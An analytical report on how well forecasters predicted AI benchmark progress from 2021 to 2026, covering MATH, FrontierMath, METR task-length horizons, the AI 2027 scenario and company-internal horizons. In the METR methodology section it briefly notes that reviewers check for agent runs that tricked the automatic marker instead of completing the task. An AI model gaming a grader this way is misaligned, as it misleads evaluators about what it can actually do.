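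Extra attempts bring diminishing returns on a whole test, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes to a long tail of very hard questions. Models soon solve the easier questions, so later gains depend on a few hard ones, whose success rates are the hardest to measure.

Allowing multiple attempts also changes the best way to use training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises model size, training data and number of attempts together. The resulting models are smaller and trained on more text than the loss law alone would imply, because smaller models can make more attempts with the same compute. A developer that plans for many attempts may therefore accept a higher loss than it could have achieved with the same training compute.

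Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows on tasks designed to elicit this effect.

### From loss to a particular task

The distance that researchers have successfully predicted depends heavily on the quantity.

| Quantity predicted | Compute, relative to the largest model or run in the fit |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code | at least 10,000 times |
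| GPT-4's pass rates on selected HumanEval problems | at least 1,000 times |
| Where an ability first appears, by fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times |
| Scores of a few percent or less, by PassUntil | about 2.6 times |
| Mathematics scores during reinforcement learning | about 2 times |

Some of the figures are lower because academic teams could not afford to train a model the size of GPT-4. But Snell and colleagues looked for their method's limit and found that it failed with models further from the point of emergence.

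Loss is easier to predict partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, but the averaging also hides individual abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives these answers a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, which is too little for anyone to see from the loss curve that the model has learned to add.

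Two models can also reach the same loss by getting better at different things. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance. Equal loss is a better guide to equal ability when the training data is the same, but developers change the data between generations, often to improve particular skills. To forecast when a model will solve a given task, developers need to test models that already solve it occasionally, or that do so after fine-tuning.

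## Forecasts of AI mathematics scores, 2021–2026

In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics questions. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the benchmark, paid forecasters to predict how that score would change over the next four years. Their forecasts, and several later sets, show how people who extrapolated from weak scores did compared with people who dismissed them.

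### Steinhardt's contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score achieved by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, on MATH and three other benchmarks. Their combined forecast for MATH was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The last figure surprised Steinhardt, who had expected MATH to stay hard for AI in the near future. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond existing models.

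On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google reported that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected that level until 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

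On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that did not face the software's limits. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. He concluded that the progress really had been surprising, and that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, though nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions.

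In log-odds, the contest forecasters' four predictions lie close to a straight line that rises by about 0.7 a year, so they had not ignored the slope. The actual score rose by 2.6 in the first year. MATH was so new that there was almost no trend to measure. A commenter on Steinhardt's results recalled that the only scores available in mid-2021 came from GPT-2 with extra training and from GPT-3, neither of which wrote out its working. Minerva had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its steps, and chose the most common answer from many attempts.

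The size of the forecast's error also depended on one result, Google's Minerva. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The commenter suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That rise would not have been enough to predict Minerva's score, but it would have justified a much wider range.

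### The second year

Forecasts for June 2023 were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares several sets of them, including his own from July 2022. He slightly overestimated the best eligible MATH score, which was 69.6%, and slightly underestimated the MMLU score. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was about as accurate as his.

Steinhardt looked at the overall trend and listed specific improvements that might raise the score, with a rough estimate of how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data too, but the list gave him a reason to expect the trend to continue.

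Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly geopolitical events, did worse. In a tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, they initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They had apparently overlooked Minerva, which came out at about the time they answered, and later raised their forecasts. On Hypermind, the median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. One participant suspected that Hypermind's graphs of current scores had anchored the less informed forecasters. Both groups had underestimated what AI could already do, so their forecasts would have been too low even if they had estimated the slope correctly.

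The official result also depended on the contest's ban on calculators. Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, almost 15 points above the official result.

### FrontierMath and a good forecast

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a much harder test, in late 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A computer marks the answer right or wrong. Most of the problems are in Tiers 1–3, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of exceptionally difficult ones.

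The best score was 2.0% at first, but OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. Around that time, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what several benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
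|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, partly because some people expected scores to keep climbing quickly, and because companies worked hard on that test. Scores passed 88% in 2026, less than a year later than forecast.

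The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. From the reasons a few dozen people gave, Epoch AI concludes that some had argued only that the test looked hard, without extending the existing trend. This is the survey's clearest example of ignoring the slope. Others had expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of closer scrutiny.

Most of the participants came from AI Digest's audience, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this were no more accurate than the rest, which suggests that optimism about AI doesn't explain the participants' success.

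Luck may have contributed to the very accurate FrontierMath forecast. Measured from o3's score, the forecast of 40% implies a gain of about 0.75 in log-odds over the year. Similar reasoning had led forecasters in Steinhardt's contest to assume nearly the same rate of gain for MATH, where the actual rate was about four times as high.

### Halfway between two trends

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger exercise, known as LEAP, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy research organisations.

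Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined the panel in August 2025. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score passed his 2026 forecast a year early, reaching 40% at the end of 2025, and rose to 94% by September 2026.

One reason Todd gives is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the earlier one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. The other reason is that he judged gains in percentages instead of log-odds. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

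In an invented example, a test score stands at 10%, and an analyst thinks its log-odds will rise by either 0.5 or 1.5 a year. After two years the score will be 23% on the slow trend and 69% on the fast one. An average slope gives 45%, which is more than 20 points off whichever trend continues. Giving 45% as a best guess may still be sensible if the analyst cannot choose between the trends, but putting a narrow range around it would be a mistake because the range would exclude the two most likely results. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three results fell within his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he had allowed for.

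Doubting the faster trend was reasonable when it was only a few months old. In Go, the steep climb that began in 2008 stopped in 2012, and people who extended it were too optimistic for the next three years. By August 2025, however, Todd had more evidence than the people who answered AI Digest's survey around the start of the year, yet he predicted a lower FrontierMath score than they did, and for a later date.

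The same panel also underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, surveyed in November and December 2025, predicted a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and puts the score reached by the end of 2025 at 53%.

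These scores are imprecise because, according to a reader's comment on the survey, the hard set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 then solved five, but this added only two to the number solved by at least one model. Pooling the models' results would have put the earlier level at 20% instead of 7% and made the jump smaller.

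The panel's forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd nevertheless finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

### A test that changed

Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

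The rise from 40% to 94% therefore probably spans two versions of the test. In the extreme case where no model could pass a faulty problem, a score of 40.7% on the old version would mean passing about 70% of the sound problems. The later gain would then be about 1.9 in log-odds instead of 3.1. The forecast of 32% was still too low, because models had already beaten it on the old version.

Even without the revision, an observer at the end of 2025 would have struggled to choose a slope. Extending the year's trend since o3 by another nine months gives 55% in September 2026. Starting the trend a few weeks earlier, at 2.0%, gives nearly 90%. The second projection is much closer to what happened, but it depends heavily on one model's jump in score.

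OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could have helped its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Anthropic did not have this access, so access cannot explain Fable 5's score of 88%.

### From test problems to unsolved ones

The largest errors concerned research. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey estimated it would take 22 years until AI could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years until it could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. More than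 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. In the same weeks, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

Other forecasters expected it sooner. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The LEAP panel's question was less strict, since an AI that substantially assisted would also count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance of success by 2040, and another quarter only 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind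 of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution came less than two years after the researchers' survey and about 28 years before its median forecast. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

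Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He had also thought there might be a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and new insights. This second assumption is separate from any mistake about the slope, as one set of forecasts shows. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions that the blog's author made in mid-January 2026, including that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, the author thought this prediction was wrong, though less clearly so than it had first seemed.

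The same author was wrong about research despite forecasting test scores much more accurately. In January the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks to measure general capability, was 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but the author guessed 80% because progress would probably slow near the top. Fable 5 reached 87% in June on the corrected version of the benchmark.

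It was reasonable to doubt that AI could do research. A FrontierMath problem has an answer that its writer already knows and a specialist can find in days, whereas specialists have failed for years to solve open problems. Treating a high score as proof that AI could solve them would have been the first-step fallacy. But the assumption that almost nothing would carry over also needed evidence, which tests on research problems could have provided. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model got six or seven of the ten research-level questions in First Proof basically right. That was well below the 88% on Tier 4, but it was hard to reconcile with the view that a famous proof was decades away.

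### Does automatic checking make mathematics special?

AI may have improved unusually fast at mathematics because computers can check so much of it. Developers can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems without paying anyone to mark the work. *Prediction on mathematics and AI*, a personal essay, argues that pure mathematics allows "almost unlimited self-play", in which a system keeps practising on problems it sets itself, and that AI is therefore likely to surpass people in mathematics before other fields.

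Checking only the final number is less useful for research, because a correct number does not guarantee a correct argument. Proof checkers such as Lean partly solve this problem. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks every step. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems already stated in Lean. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Most work outside mathematics has no equivalent check, so a company, for example, cannot run a program to find out whether a business plan is right.

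If this argument is correct, the mathematics forecasts are a poor guide to how far people underestimate AI in other fields. The other results in the same exercises only partly support the argument. Computers can also mark the altered images in CIFAR-10 and the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, yet both scores were below the forecasts. Automatic marking makes it easier for models to practise, but doesn't guarantee that they will improve faster than people expect.

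Mathematics was not far ahead of programming in 2026 either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, higher than its overall score of 164. But programming, like mathematics, is easy to check by machine, so this comparison provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

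Forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark scores have a mixed record. AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters thought AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and by October 2026 it had not.

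## Task length as a measure of progress

Task length has no maximum, unlike the score on FrontierMath, which was close to saturation by September 2026. METR rates an AI system by how long people need for the tasks it can complete, so the scale is in hours and minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's graph of the results with helping to start a campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

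### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI agents, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as one hour. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

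The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the version of the task set that METR introduced in January 2026 contains 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute.

METR then gives an AI model a set of tools and has it attempt every task six times. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked that program instead of doing the task. Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

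ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For a hypothetical agent with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on a 16-minute task and 24% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times out of five, is 13 minutes.

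Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

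### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR published doubling times for both versions, using models released up to late 2025.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
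|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time by a fifth. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

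On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), drawing on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year. With a doubling time of 4.3 months the factor is about 7, and with 3.6 months it is about 10. The fall from 7 to 3.6 months does not by itself show that progress sped up during 2026, because the original tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models since 2024.

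Estimates of the doubling time over short periods rest on few models and vary a lot. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, so GPT-5's shorter horizon was a disappointment. A model with a horizon longer than eight hours arrived about six months later.

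### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

METR can estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time only if it has enough tasks the agent can't complete. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 took about 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

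When an agent solves most of these tasks, the 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. If the invented agent's successor solved 75% of 16-hour tasks, with the same β of 0.6, its horizon would be 57 hours. At 70% it would be 43 hours, and at 80% it would be 79 hours. With about 30 long tasks, a difference of five percentage points could easily arise by chance.

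Claude Opus 4.6 was already in this region in February 2026, when METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is ordinary saturation, since a set of tasks can only measure horizons up to some maximum, even though a scale in hours has no upper limit.

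### A backtest from 2022

METR estimates task lengths of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the three oldest models on the graph. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the same figure for GPT-2, and AI Directory's *METR chart AI models doubling task length every seven months* puts the best models at about 30 seconds around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

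A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these three horizons against their models' release dates (February 2019, May 2020 and March 2022) implies that the horizon doubles every nine months. Extending the line to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a horizon of ten minutes. METR measured that model's horizon at 56 minutes with the original tasks and 60 minutes with Time Horizon 1.1.

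The projection was too low by a factor of about six, and the line would not have reached an hour until early 2027. But a forecast that AI would stay at GPT-3.5's level would have been too low by a factor of about 100. Adding GPT-4, released in March 2023, improves the projection considerably. It shortens the doubling time to between seven and eight months and raises the prediction for February 2025 to 22 minutes with the newer estimate for GPT-4, or 33 with the older one.

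This is not a true backtest, because METR made these measurements years later, with tasks that did not exist in 2022. The early horizons also depend on a few dozen tiny tasks, such as picking the right file or command. Still, anyone with access to the three models in 2022 could have timed people on a list of short tasks, tested the models on the same tasks and drawn the same line.

The seven-month trend can be tested in the same way on later models. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it predicts about two and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes. For autumn 2026, about 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts less than seven hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take about a working week.

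METR's blog post on the original paper noted that the trend since 2024 might be a better guide than the longer one, and that using it would bring the predicted arrival of month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR put the possible faster rate at one doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported it. A four-month doubling time would have predicted a time horizon of about 27 hours for the autumn of 2026, which is less than a 40-hour working week, and a three-month doubling time would have predicted about 81 hours, which is more than one.

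### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest task horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because the recent pace might be faster than that trend, Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

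Five weeks later, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, this was already more than half the rise Cotra had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. Cotra found it more persuasive that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the estimate would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

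If GPT-6 Astra's working week means about 40 hours, the November result was at the upper edge of Cotra's January range. The January estimate was too low by a factor of about 1.7, while the revised one was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. So far, the January forecast, which started from the long-run trend and allowed for a faster one, has been more accurate than the revision. Newer models may score higher before the year ends, however, and METR's new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length, since Kwa and colleagues found that agents do much worse on "messier" work.

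Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. Several people cannot usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a month-long project usually divides into parts. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much larger projects by working with other agents, in which case its horizon would understate what the team could do. METR already excludes the simplest cases by counting 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

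### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very rapidly. Its time-horizon curve is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Readers began comparing the curve with results that August. In the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 did not close the gap in November, since even its 50% horizon was only about five hours. Another commenter noted that *AI 2027* projected that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. The actual score reached 75%, about half of the expected gain, and was still below 85% the following February.

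The scenario's more important forecast, about the speed of AI research, has done better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. METR gave a wide range for that acceleration, so "several months" is uncertain too. But the comparison suggests that the scenario could have predicted 2025 benchmark progress too early without making the same error in its later forecasts.

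### Could the curve level off?

Growth that has fitted an exponential well so far could still plateau later. METR replies that growth shows no sign of slowing. If an S-shaped curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. In March 2025, METR also compared other shapes and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

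That is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Arguments about what drives the growth are more useful. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, when that training takes up a large share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than the rest. The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

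### Uncertain human times

Many of the task lengths are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them are experts' estimates instead of measured times, and where METR did time people, it typically had about four attempts per task. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack an employee's knowledge of the project.

If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, and the line on the graph would move up without getting steeper. The slope is wrong only if the error changes with task length. If METR overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two and its shortest ones not at all, one of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would be false, making the long-run rate about 8% too fast. One false doubling would distort the rate much more between Claude 3.7 Sonnet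 and Opus 4.5, when the horizon doubled fewer than two and a half times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A possible bias that remains untested is that, if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should and the true slope would be steeper.

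A separate benchmark shows the same contrast between level and slope. *WeirdML time horizons* used language models to estimate how long people would need for a set of machine-learning problems, then corrected the estimates using the author's own predictions for three of them. The correction made the horizons three to eight times shorter. The doubling time was 5.7 months, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 6.8. That range includes, or very nearly includes, METR's figures for models since 2023 on both sets of tasks.

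Having too few tasks near the 50% point can also distort a reading. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but on none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down, giving a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's larger set of tasks gave a horizon of 60 minutes, so in this case the poor fit made little difference to the graph.

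### Equal multiples are not equally hard

In METR's formula, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve that could rise at varying rates but never fall. They also built a fuller model that estimates each task's difficulty from the results of every system that attempted it.

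Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. On tasks not used for fitting, the new models predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. The largest changes were for systems of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

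Some of the growth on METR's graph in those years was therefore less of an achievement than it looked, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their own estimates of each system's ability, without converting them to minutes, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons. Because METR fits one straight relationship across all the tasks, the flat stretch barely affects how it ranks or spaces the systems. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may in effect have been measuring general ability at these tasks and reporting it in units of time.

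The finding matters more for extrapolation, because nobody knows whether difficulty rises at the same rate between week-long and month-long tasks as it does between hour-long and day-long ones. Another flat stretch there would make the horizon rise quickly with little improvement in the systems, and a steep stretch would make steady improvement look like a plateau.

Gregory Lewis makes a more radical objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis thinks that benchmark results may show only which system is better, not by how much. If so, no graph of them can show whether progress is speeding up. Hours of human work are a partial answer, because a customer can put a price on them. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete week-long software tasks does not need each hour to represent an equal amount of ability. The objection is stronger against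 claims about the speed of AI progress in general.

### Success half of the time

Critics say that a 50% success rate is too lenient a standard, because an agent that fails half its tasks needs constant checking. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings, so the stricter standard would delay reaching any given task length by about 16 months if the doubling time is seven months, or about eight months if it is 3.6 months.

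An 80% success rate is still too low for many jobs. The logistic curve for the hypothetical agent with a 64-minute horizon gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, but this extrapolates the curve far beyond the range where it has been checked. METR says an accurate measurement would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin it. It expects the 99% trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. That is plausible, but driverless cars improved for years before they were reliable enough to operate without a human driver.

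### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. Naam reports that, at the same 80% success rate, benchmarks implied far longer horizons than the companies saw in practice.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
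|---|---|---|
| For the company's own model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| For the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| From the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) confirms the direction of the gap, noting that OpenAI itself reported worse performance on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

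Critics told Naam that the Epoch Capabilities Index might be the wrong basis for the comparison. The benchmark-based figures in the first two rows were converted from scores on that index, not measured by METR. METR's own update provides a check. If the best 50% horizon was about 40 hours and the 80% horizon was five times shorter, the 80% horizon was about eight hours, not 26.7. That would reduce the gap with OpenAI's internal figure from 133-fold to about 40-fold, close to the ratio for OpenAI's own model. The conversion therefore exaggerates the gap in the second row, but a large gap remains.

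Another reply was that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use. A lead by Anthropic could help explain why the best model's estimated horizon was so much longer than those inside the other two companies, but it cannot explain the first row, which compares each company's internal results with the estimate for its own model.

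Critics also suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible, which could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible for anyone, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the others. For the invented agent, that cuts the 80% horizon from 13 minutes to less than three. If 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but nobody does this for an employee's daily requests.

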